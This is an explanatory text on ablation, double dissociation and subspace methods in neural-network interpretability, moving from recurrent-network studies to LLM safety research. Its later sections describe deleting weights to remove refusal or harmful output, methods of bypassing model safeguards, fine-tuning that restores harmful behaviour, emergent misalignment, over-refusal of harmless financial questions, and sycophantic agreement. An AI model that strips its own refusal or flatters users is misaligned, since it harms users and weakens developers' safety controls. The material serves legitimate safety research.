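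Now suppose the researcher describes the same activity using two new axes, rotated by 45 degrees. Both units rise together along the first axis, while one rises as the other falls along the second. The first coordinate depends only on a, and the second only on b. If the researcher sets the first coordinate to zero and converts back to the original axes, unit 1 is at b and unit 2 is at −b. Their sum is zero, so the network performs at chance on task A, but their difference still gives the right answer to task B.

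| Ablated | Accuracy on A (%) | Accuracy on B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Unit 1 | 75 | 75 |
| Unit 2 | 75 | 75 |
| First new axis | 50 | 100 |
| Second new axis | 100 | 50 |

Ablating units shows no dissociation, while ablating the new axes shows a perfect double dissociation in the same network.

A rotation may not be enough to separate two variables, a and b. If unit 1 equals a + b and unit 2 equals b, then changing a changes only unit 1, while changing b changes both units equally. These two directions are 45 degrees apart, and a rotation keeps its axes at right angles, so it cannot align one axis with each direction. A more general linear map can separate the variables by taking unit 1 minus unit 2, which equals a, as its first coordinate and unit 2, which equals b, as its second.

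### Three kinds of map

Saha and colleagues built a test around this idea. They multiply a layer's activations, h, by a square matrix, Q, to get the same number of new coordinates:

z = Qh

They divide these coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. The test has three levels, which differ in what Q may do:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
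- An orthogonal map can also rotate the axes, but it preserves all lengths and angles.
- A general invertible map can also stretch and skew the space, as long as another matrix can undo the change. The researchers limit its condition number, the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch.

Every permutation is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is invertible, so each class of maps includes the one before. If a double dissociation appears only after a rotation, the two functions are separable but not aligned with the units.

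For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two linear readouts, one to produce the correct output for task A from the A block alone and the other to do the same for task B from the B block alone. This training favors blocks that contain enough information for their own task, but it does not directly penalize information useful to the other task.

The researchers then ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they converted its activity to the new coordinates, set one block to zero, converted the result back with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue.

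### Motion and colour

Saha and colleagues summarise the results with a double dissociation index:

index = smaller on-target loss − larger off-target loss

If the result is negative, the index is zero. A positive index means that even the weaker of the two intended effects exceeds the worst off-target damage.

They applied it to ten networks, each with 256 tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a cue indicating which to report. The table shows average accuracy after ablations with a general linear map.

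| Subspace ablated | Motion accuracy (%) | Colour accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Residual | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The on-target losses are 36.4 points for motion and 31.4 for colour. The off-target losses are 3.6 points for colour and 2.6 for motion. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

The index can in principle approach 1, but guessing gives 50% accuracy on a task with two answers, so these networks could lose only 37.2 percentage points of accuracy. This limited the index to 0.372, and the result is about three-quarters of that maximum. Comparing raw indices between tasks with different chance levels can therefore be misleading.

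Ablating units or rotated axes gave an index near zero, whether the blocks had two dimensions or 50. With a general linear map, the index rose until each block had 15 to 20 dimensions and then levelled off. As in the second invented example, the directions that matter for motion and colour are therefore probably not at right angles to each other.

The result passes the crossover test and is good evidence of selective dependence. The evidence for separate parts is mixed. Ablating the residual subspace lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks, which means both depend on directions outside their own blocks. But with only the motion and colour blocks left, accuracy was still 72%, well above chance, so those two blocks can support much of the performance on their own.

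The experiment does not establish that the two tasks use separate computations. Both tasks require the network to combine noisy evidence over time and choose a side. The two subspaces might carry motion and colour evidence to a shared process that does this. Ablating either subspace would then remove the evidence for one task and leave the shared process working.

### Eleven tasks in one network

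Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 tasks at once, following the design in which Yang and colleagues had found clusters of specialised units. They first compared two tasks with little in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports the direction of the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used tanh and others softplus, whose output is always positive.

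| Parts ablated | Index, softplus networks | Index, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units grouped by how much they varied in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Units grouped by the best permutation found | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, ablating units was enough to reveal the double dissociation. In the tanh networks, about 30% of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, but ablating units did so much off-target damage that the index was zero. Only the subspace ablations clearly separated the tasks in these networks.

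The softplus result also shows that training did not find the best general linear map for dissociating the tasks. Every rotation is a general linear map, so the best general map must score at least as high as the best rotation. The general map that training found had a slightly lower index than the rotation, 0.70 against 0.73.

Two other pairs of tasks overlapped. Both included the comparison of two stimuli, paired in one case with the same comparison across a delay and in the other with a version in which the network also had to ignore irrelevant stimuli. Even with the most favourable block size and condition-number limit, the index for a general linear map was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

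The method therefore does not produce a double dissociation for every pair of tasks. But the overlapping tasks may still have separate parts despite these low scores. The delayed comparison needs everything the immediate one does, plus memory, so a researcher could find at most a single dissociation, as with the hierarchical theory of memory.

### Could a flexible map create the split?

A general invertible map can turn any set of independent directions into separate axes. Finding such axes is therefore not evidence of modularity, and the argument for it depends on the effects of ablating them.

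Saha and colleagues ran two controls on the motion and colour networks. For each learned map, they generated 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching but different orientations. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers.

| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Learned from the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Learned from shuffled answers | 0.010 |
| Random, with matched stretching | 0.0009 |

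None of the control maps matched the learned map for the same network. The random maps are a weak control, though, because deleting a few random directions out of 256 should hardly affect either task. The shuffled answers are a better control because they also go through the search. But shuffling leaves no real structure for the search to find, so this control does not show what the search would find for two real tasks that share a mechanism.

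Another control did use real labels for overlapping functions. The researchers used a vision model called Swin-Base and images of ten handwritten digits in 100 artistic styles. They tried to separate content from style, and then content from digit category. The exact content of an image determines which digit it shows, so no block can hold the content without also holding the category. They scored each block by its relative advantage over the other block at finding images that matched on its own property. The style block scored 0.57, but the category block scored −0.08, so it was slightly worse than the content block at finding images of the same digit.

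This control and the overlapping task pairs are the best evidence that the method does not create false dissociations. But in most of these cases one function includes the other, so a double dissociation was already unlikely. A harder test would use two tasks that have separate inputs but must depend on the same known mechanism, such as two additions that a network's designers force through a single adder. A double dissociation there would show that separate inputs are enough to produce one.

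The restriction to linear maps also matters. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, interventions through such maps had the predicted effect 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues note that requiring the maps to be linear avoids this problem.

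Even a linear map can be fragile if it stretches some directions far more than others. Suppose unit 1 is a + b and unit 2 is only 0.01 × b. To recover b, the map has to multiply unit 2 by 100, and to recover a, it has to subtract the result from unit 1. Noise of 0.01 in unit 2 causes an error of 1 in both estimates, which is as large as a and b. This map has a condition number of about 200. When Saha and colleagues varied the block sizes for Swin-Base, some maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. Most were much lower, and content and style also separated at lower values.

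The researchers' method of selecting maps raises a further doubt. Every 100 training rounds, they calculated a proxy for the double dissociation index and kept the version of the map with the highest value so far. This selection favoured dissociation, although the training objective rewarded sufficient information. Testing on new trials guards against noise but does not show that the chosen map is typical of those that would serve the two tasks equally well. Reporting the index for every saved version would show how much the result depends on this choice.

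### Information that a network holds but does not use

Researchers often look for directions that predict a variable, assuming that the network uses them. Saha and colleagues tested this assumption in the motion and colour networks. They used linear regression to find the axis that best predicted motion strength from the network's activity, and did the same for colour. The predictions explained 77% of the variation in motion and 76% in colour, but removing either axis at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

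This can happen in at least two ways. Suppose two units both carry the variable *a*, but only the first connects to the output. The second predicts *a* perfectly, but ablating it has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it. If both units connect to the output, either one may be enough without the other. Saha and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, in which the computation is spread over many directions. The rise in the index up to 15 or 20 dimensions supports this view.

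The result was even more extreme for the cue that determined which evidence the network had to report. A single axis explained over 99.9% of the cue's variation, but removing that axis also changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The network receives the cue again at every time step, so it may not need to store the cue along that axis.

The same distinction limits what the results for vision and language models can show. These models had no pair of simple tasks to train on, so Saha and colleagues used matched examples. For vision, they combined photographs with artistic styles and trained the map to place images of the same scene close together in one block and images in the same style close together in the other. For language, they used paraphrases, and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words.

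They then tested retrieval by finding an example's nearest neighbours in each block. With a general linear map of Swin-Base, neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely as those in the content block to share an image's style, but a fifth as likely to share its content. With a permutation, both ratios were close to 1. Other vision models gave similar results, except for the ResNet family, in which style retrieval was weak. Grammar and meaning also separated in three language models, though many paraphrases shared words with the original sentence, which makes matching by meaning easier.

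Retrieval shows that information about content is easier to find in one block than in the other, but not that the model needs that block to recognise objects. Although the paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, the researchers did not remove a block from the vision or language models and test whether an ability was lost. They propose this as a next step, for example removing the content subspace and testing whether the model can still judge texture but no longer recognises objects. Until someone does this, the vision and language results are evidence about where information is, and only the recurrent network results are evidence of a functional double dissociation.

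### Subspaces that mislead

Even a direction that changes a network's behaviour may play no part in its normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network of three units that simply outputs its input:

- Unit 1 copies the input, but the output ignores it.
- Unit 2 is always zero, but the output would count any activity in it twice.
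- Unit 3 copies the input, and the output reads it.

An input of 1 gives activations of 1, 0 and 1, and an output of 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. Suppose a researcher uses activation patching on the direction in which units 1 and 2 rise together, replacing the activity along it with the activity from a run on the input 5. The activations become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, although neither unit normally affects the output. The patch changes the output because unit 1 varies with the input, and patching transfers that variation to unit 2, which activates a path that the network never uses.

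Ablation can mislead in the same way. Setting the activity along this direction to zero changes the activations to 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the output falls from 1 to 0. The network's output seems to depend on the direction, although deleting units 1 and 2 would not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using the same task as Gong and colleagues, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They searched an MLP block that contributes little to this task for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching the best direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but only by 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Patching the whole block slightly increased the preference for the correct name. By contrast, patching a direction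 in the residual stream had nearly the same effect with and without its apparently irrelevant part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test can also reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of unit 3's own direction counts as irrelevant. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the one unit that carries the signal. Wu and colleagues regard such effects as facts about network geometry, not illusions.

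They also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that answers are too coarse a measure, because several components often contribute to the same task, and one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

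Wu and colleagues are right that the test is not decisive. But Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP block's weights with random ones. A direction that works in a random block cannot reflect anything the block has learned, so "illusion" seems fair in that case.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier components cannot bypass it. They also recommend using other evidence to check what a direction does. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first recommendation and, as a further safeguard, chooses subspaces whose activity is as independent as possible. In the three-unit network, units 1 and 3 always carry the same value, so this criterion would count against separating them.

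The underlying problem, as with replacement values for units, is that an intervention can create activity that no normal input produces. Suppose all of a network's normal activity lies within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens for almost any shape if a researcher tries enough combinations, and reports such shifts with three common methods. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway.

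How often this happens in practice is less clear. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and responded only when an intervention pushed activity out of its normal range. Liu and Chen then searched for directions that changed the model's choice between "he" and "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathway. A search like this will therefore often find directions that work through a hidden pathway if the model has one.

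In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B relied on such units. The check for out-of-range units detected at most 2.6% of the interventions that depended on a planted pathway when each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

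The same question applies to Saha and colleagues' ablations, because setting a block to zero may also produce unusual activity. Researchers could instead replace the block's values with values from other trials, and check whether the units and their combinations stay within their normal range. If they did, and the double dissociation between motion and colour persisted, a hidden pathway would be a much less likely explanation.

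## Ablation experiments on safety-related behaviours

If a harmful behaviour dissociates from useful ones, a developer may be able to remove it and keep the useful ones. Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for such a dissociation in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They studied how the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B produce harmful text once the models have stopped refusing.

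### Choosing which weights to delete

Orgad and colleagues first collected harmful responses from versions of the models with disabled safeguards. They then gave every weight a score:

score = weight × gradient of the loss

The loss measures how unlikely the harmful response is under the model, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as a weight increases. Deleting a weight changes the loss by roughly minus its score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful response less likely. If the gradient were +0.2, deleting the weight would make the harmful response more likely. The candidates for deletion were the weights with the most negative scores.

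Many of these weights might also be necessary for ordinary tasks. The researchers therefore scored all the weights again on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and protected those with the largest effects. They deleted only the unprotected candidates.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004% of the weights were candidates for deletion and 0.07% were on the protected list. The method ultimately deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, so roughly three-quarters or more of Llama's candidates must have been protected. Most of the weights with the largest contributions to harmful responses also mattered for ordinary tasks, and the method deleted the specialised remainder.

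### Effects on harmful and harmless requests

The researchers tested the models on new requests in five categories, including malware, hate speech and privacy violations. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, according to how willingly the model complied and how specific and relevant the content was. The intact models refuse most such requests, so the researchers also used eight methods of bypassing safeguards.

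Orgad and colleagues report that harmfulness fell by between 32% and more than 99% across 12 combinations of model and method, covering five of these methods. A demanding combination of two other methods left more of the behaviour. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the ablated Qwen models still scored 0.13 and 0.46. On the requests used to tune the method, the same combination gave reductions of 82% to 95% for ablations that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most five points. Tuning may explain part of this gap.

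Ablation slightly but measurably reduced general abilities. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. Instruction following declined most, partly because the ablated models refused more often. On harmless questions about financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models rarely refused these questions outright, but Qwen2.5-14B began apologising in 73% of its answers. Models learn to refuse many financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so the deleted weights may help them distinguish acceptable questions from similar unacceptable ones.

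When the ablated models could not refuse a harmful request, they often produced repetitive or meaningless text. This text scores low on harmfulness, so general damage could explain the result. However, the models' answers to trivia questions were as coherent as before ablation, which suggests that the breakdown was largely confined to harmful requests.

### One mechanism for many kinds of harm?

To find out whether different harms depend on the same weights, the researchers ablated weights chosen using one category of request and tested the model on another. They excluded requests that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Ablating the weights chosen using malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly every other pair of categories gave a similar result.

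In the cross-task ablation matrix, deleting the weights for one category also causes large losses on others, so the categories do not each have a separate mechanism. The deleted weights might support something common to compliant answers, such as continuing with a forbidden topic, rather than knowledge of any particular harm.

The weight lists for different harms also overlapped considerably, but they had almost no overlap with a list for trivia questions. The comparison with trivia is less informative because the method had already excluded weights that were important for ordinary instructions, so the lists cannot be used to count how many of those weights harmful responses and trivia answers share.

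Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, found less consistency in the weights behind refusal. They identified these weights separately with ten sets of harmful requests, then divided the number of weights identified with all ten sets by the number identified with at least one. With a score from the same family as the one above, the ratio was between 0.28 and 0.46. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 after they excluded weights needed for ordinary tasks.

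Li and colleagues concluded that current methods do not identify a stable safety region. Their measure is strict because it counts a weight as shared only if it appears on all ten lists. Even so, the lists overlap far more than ten random lists of 1% of the weights would, since those would have almost nothing in common. But a developer who protected the weights on any one list would miss many that appear on the others.

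### Producing harmful text and refusing

Orgad and colleagues also deleted weights that support refusal and measured how each ablation affected four abilities: producing harmful text, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and recognising harmful requests. When a model would have refused to answer, they bypassed refusal before measuring the other abilities. They measured refusal rates in separate tests without a bypass.

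| Model | Weights deleted | Harmfulness (0–1) | Refusal rate (%) | Explanation quality (1–5) | Harmful requests recognised (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.55 | 85 | 4.6 | 99 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful response | 0.04 | 99 | 4.2 | 100 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 0.73 | 6 | 3.0 | 99 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Explanation | 0.03 | 23 | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
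| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 0.17 | 100 | 5.0 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmful response | 0.00 | 100 | 3.9 | 90 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Refusal | 0.78 | 4 | 3.7 | 63 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Explanation | 0.51 | 98 | 3.7 | 99 | 0 |

Deleting the harmful-response weights almost eliminated harmful text and left refusal intact, while deleting the refusal weights did the opposite. The researchers counted refusals by keywords, and Liu and colleagues found that such counts can change when the wording changes but the behaviour doesn't. In this experiment, though, the harmfulness score rose as refusals disappeared, so the models did comply more.

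This double dissociation passes the crossover test, but a single setting for willingness to comply could still produce it, as in the refusal threshold example. This is a serious possibility because the researchers chose the refusal weights from the opposite end of the same ranking, where deleting weights made harmful responses more likely.

The models with both kinds of weight deleted provide better evidence. They could no longer refuse, but their harmful responses were much less useful than those of models missing only the refusal weights. These low scores on both abilities complete a reversed association, which a single willingness setting cannot explain.

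Two other findings suggest that the two behaviours rely on partly separate weights. An older method of removing refusal had a similar effect, although it deletes about 2,600 times as many weights and almost none of them were on the new refusal list. Refusal also depended on a narrow part of the network, since deleting the older method's weights in five to seven consecutive layers removed it as effectively as deleting them everywhere. For harmful responses, no stretch of up to a quarter of the layers was enough in any model, and even half was not enough in the two Qwen models.

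### Recognising and explaining harm

After losing the harmful-response weights, both models could still recognise most harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful content is separate from understanding it.

Deleting the harmful-response weights did impair understanding, though. Llama wrongly flagged 32% of harmless requests, up from 2%, and Qwen's explanation score fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Deleting Qwen's explanation weights lowered that score only slightly more, to 3.7. In Llama, deleting the explanation weights also made responses to harmful requests incoherent, which explains the low harmfulness score in that row. So neither model shows a clean double dissociation between producing harmful text and explaining harm.

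Qwen could lose nearly all its ability to recognise harmful requests and still explain them well, scoring 4.5. In Llama, however, the researchers found no way to remove recognition without also damaging trivia accuracy and coherence.

The ablation spared much of the models' ability to explain why something was harmful, but it also made them refuse more often. Without a bypass, the ablated models refused at least 99% of requests for such explanations, compared with 50% for the intact Llama and 1% for the intact Qwen.

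### Controls and limits

Deleting random weights, matched to the originals in number, size and location within the network, had essentially no effect on harmfulness or general ability, so the result depended on which weights were deleted. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness, but by less than deleting the top-ranked ones. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models. At least in Llama, the contribution to harmful responses seems to decrease gradually down the ranking, with no clear boundary.

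Another control applied the method to factual knowledge. In all three models, deleting weights chosen for trivia questions lowered trivia accuracy and harmfulness roughly in proportion. Orgad and colleagues infer that the method cannot isolate every ability, and therefore that the separability of harmful responses is a real property of the models. The control may exaggerate the contrast, because harmless instructions often require facts, so the protected list may have spared the most specialised factual weights.

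In the same control, deleting the weights for harmful responses largely spared factual knowledge, but deleting the weights for factual knowledge impaired both abilities. This is a single dissociation, as one would expect if a useful harmful answer needs facts as well as something more specific.

The researchers claim that the deleted weights are necessary for the behaviour, not that they are sufficient. Keeping only those weights and deleting the rest makes the model collapse. The claim of necessity also holds only until the model is trained further, because training can create a replacement. After training on 30 harmful examples, the ablated models largely recovered the behaviour. Some of the recovered responses had the format of a harmful answer but little usable content, and a second AI judge rated them as less useful than those of intact models given the same training. The ablation made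 the models less able to produce harmful text but did not erase most of the knowledge behind it.

These results are good evidence of selective dependence. They support a claim of separate parts only for the small set of weights left after the exclusions. They provide little evidence of separate computations, because nobody has worked out what operation those weights perform.

### Does alignment training create the separation?

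Alignment training teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. To test whether this training also makes harmful responses easier to remove, Orgad and colleagues deleted progressively more weights from models at different stages of training and compared the reduction in harmfulness with the loss of trivia accuracy. Without lowering trivia accuracy by more than five points, they could reduce harmfulness by 92% in the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 48% in the version without alignment training.

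OLMo-3-7B allowed a more detailed comparison because its developers released versions from successive training stages. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness for the same loss of accuracy. For the last column, the researchers also removed the model's ability to refuse.

| Stage of training | Reduction with refusal intact (%) | Reduction with refusal removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37 | Not tested |
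| Mid-training | 46 | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70 | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82 | 39 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98 | 83 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99 | 73 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses. Most of the reduction at that stage came from more refusals, since the reduction shrank by more than half when the model could not refuse. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, was followed by a large reduction that did not depend on refusal. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed a reduction of only 12% with refusal removed.

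The researchers infer that alignment training concentrates the weights critical for harmful responses into a smaller, more separable set, but acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training. The pretrained Qwen models also complicate the comparison, because harmful responses were already separable in them, with a 93% or 94% reduction. Those models refused 40% or more of the requests, so their pretraining data may have included examples of refusal. Separability also varied with model size. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed none, while the two largest showed the most.

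Alignment training might also make harmful responses more fragile without reorganising the weights behind them. In Bullinaria's networks, exceptions failed before regular words because they had less margin for error. If preference training reduces that margin for harmful responses, fewer deletions will be enough to stop them. With refusal removed, OLMo's harmfulness was about the same before preference optimisation (0.60) as after it (0.64), but a response can stay the same while its margin shrinks. Testing the models with increasing random damage would help distinguish fragility from reorganisation. If harmful responses failed well before ordinary ones only in the later versions, fragility would explain at least part of the change.

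Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, came closer to a controlled comparison of training methods. They took the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and used three methods to train each to refuse harmful requests: imitation, imitation with explanations of why a request is safe or harmful, and preference optimisation. They then replaced activations to find the components that most influenced refusal. In Llama, an attention head had the largest effect after plain imitation, and a late MLP block had the largest effect after training with explanations. Preference optimisation spread the effect over several MLP blocks.

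The training method therefore seems to affect how a model implements refusal, although the preference data could not match the other data exactly. But no method produced a refusal mechanism that was spread over many components, separable from general ability and correctable through small edits. Nguyen and colleagues studied refusal, not the production of harmful text, so their results do not contradict those from OLMo. However, they count against assuming that alignment training makes every safety-related behaviour separable.

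### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested whether they could prevent this spread by deleting weights before training. They trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports and finance.

For each kind, they trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples, collected its responses to 1,000 other prompts, and used the responses to score the weights of the original model. They deleted the chosen weights from the original and then trained it on the same 5,000 examples. They counted a response as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training.

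The deletions reduced emergent misalignment in every model and for every kind of advice. Deleting weights chosen with one kind of advice usually also reduced the misalignment caused by another. Random deletions did not help, and deleting the harmful-response weights from the main experiment helped only occasionally. Emergent misalignment and harmful responses therefore seem to depend on largely different weights. Some deletions had harmful side effects, such as a marked fall in coding ability when the extreme-sports weights were deleted from Qwen2.5-14B.

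The researchers tested the ablated models on the same prompts they had used to choose which weights to ablate. After the same training, these models gave bad advice about as strongly as the intact ones, so a failure to learn the bad advice does not explain why they generalised it less. The ablation therefore separated learning a narrow behaviour from generalising it. This is a single dissociation, because no ablation blocked the narrow behaviour but left generalisation intact. The reverse may be impossible if generalising the behaviour depends on learning it first.

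### Safety subspaces in training updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached a much more negative conclusion about separability. Some proposed defences assume that alignment changes a model's weights along particular directions, and that developers can preserve safety by controlling later changes along them. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption in four experiments, using five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

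The researchers first calculated the alignment update, which is the aligned model's weights minus the original model's. They then used singular value decomposition to split the update to each weight matrix into directions, ranked by how much they contribute to the total change. They also repeated their tests with updates from safety-only training. In every case, they tested whether the top-ranked directions were specific to safety.

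In one experiment, aligned models were trained on either mathematics problems or harmful responses, and only the part of each update that lay along the top alignment directions was kept. These directions held no greater share of the harmful updates than of the mathematics updates. But changes along them affected both mathematical ability and harmfulness more than equally large changes along random directions did. Any training therefore seems to be effective along the top directions.

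The next experiment used a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Removing the top alignment directions from the resulting update lowered mathematical accuracy and harmfulness together. Compared with removing random directions, it cost more accuracy and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. The results for Qwen2.5-3B show how little selectivity there was. The full update raised accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. With only half of the directions kept, the results were:

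| Directions kept | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Harmfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Top alignment directions | 65 | 1.69 |
| Random directions | 64 | 1.57 |

The researchers then compared the main directions of different updates. If a safety subspace existed, they expected alignment training and harmful training to share it, since both change safety. Instead, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. For models trained purely for safety, the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

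The last experiment compared activations instead of weights. The main directions of activity for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped no more with each other than with those for mathematics prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that defences based on linear subspaces are fundamentally limited.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict arises because one group examined individual weights and the other examined directions. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million weights, and 0.001% of them is about 168. Even 1% of the directions in that matrix, or about 40, can involve every weight. A few specialised weights could therefore be critical for harmful responses without noticeably affecting the top directions of an update.

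The search methods also differed. Orgad and colleagues excluded weights that were important for ordinary tasks, while Ponkshe and colleagues took the largest directions of an update without excluding those that also served useful learning. One would expect to find shared machinery in the largest directions. Saha and colleagues trained a map to find subspaces for each task and found a double dissociation that neither units nor rotated axes revealed. The failure to find a safety subspace among the largest directions is therefore good evidence against defences that rely on those directions, but weak evidence that no separable subspace exists.

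*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites the overlap between safety and useful learning, then describes the weights in new coordinates intended to separate the components critical for safety from those that adapt to new tasks. If this works, part of the overlap depends on how researchers divide up the weights.

The studies also tested different things. Deleting weights from a finished model tests what the model uses to produce a response, while filtering an update tests which changes teach it something new. The recovery after 30 examples suggests that training can restore a behaviour through weights the model did not previously use for it. Harmful responses can therefore depend on a separable set of weights even if no comparable set controls whether a model can learn to produce them.

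The emergent-misalignment experiment does not contradict the finding that useful and harmful learning share their main directions, though it comes closest because it also concerns later training. Deleting a few weights before that training selectively reduced the spread of bad behaviour, whereas filtering updates reduced useful and harmful learning together. The two results are compatible because the ablated models still learned the narrow harmful behaviour. Both groups could test their claims on the same models by taking one update from mixed training and comparing the effect of cancelling it at the specialised weights with the effect of removing an equal amount along the top alignment directions.

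### Different kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users too readily or to flatter them, might be one behaviour or several. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement with a true claim and with exaggerated praise. In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats a user's false claim although it can give the right answer.

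The experiments used arithmetic problems and simple factual statements. The direction for each behaviour was the difference between a layer's average activations with and without that behaviour, much like the patterns that made other models' text resemble aphasia. Steering adds this direction to the activations to strengthen the behaviour, or subtracts it to weaken the behaviour.

The table shows the change in how often each behaviour occurred, in percentage points, averaged over all layers. The last column gives the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours.

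| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is fairly strong. Praise had its own direction throughout Qwen3-30B, and steering along that direction changed praise much more than it changed agreement, even in Llama.

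Floor and ceiling effects make the two kinds of agreement harder to separate with these figures. The unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims and agreed with every true one, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. If the model had a single setting for agreeing with the user, turning it up from this baseline would increase agreement only with false claims, and turning it down would reduce agreement only with true ones. One setting could therefore produce the whole pattern, and the result would fail the crossover test.

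Other results in the study count against this explanation. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in Qwen3-30B's early layers but nearly at right angles by layer 25. Steering also remained selective after Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the directions for the other two behaviours. On a harder set of 2,451 questions, the unsteered model's answers agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time, so sycophantic agreement was no longer near its floor. Steering sycophantic agreement on these questions changed it 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours, while the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9.

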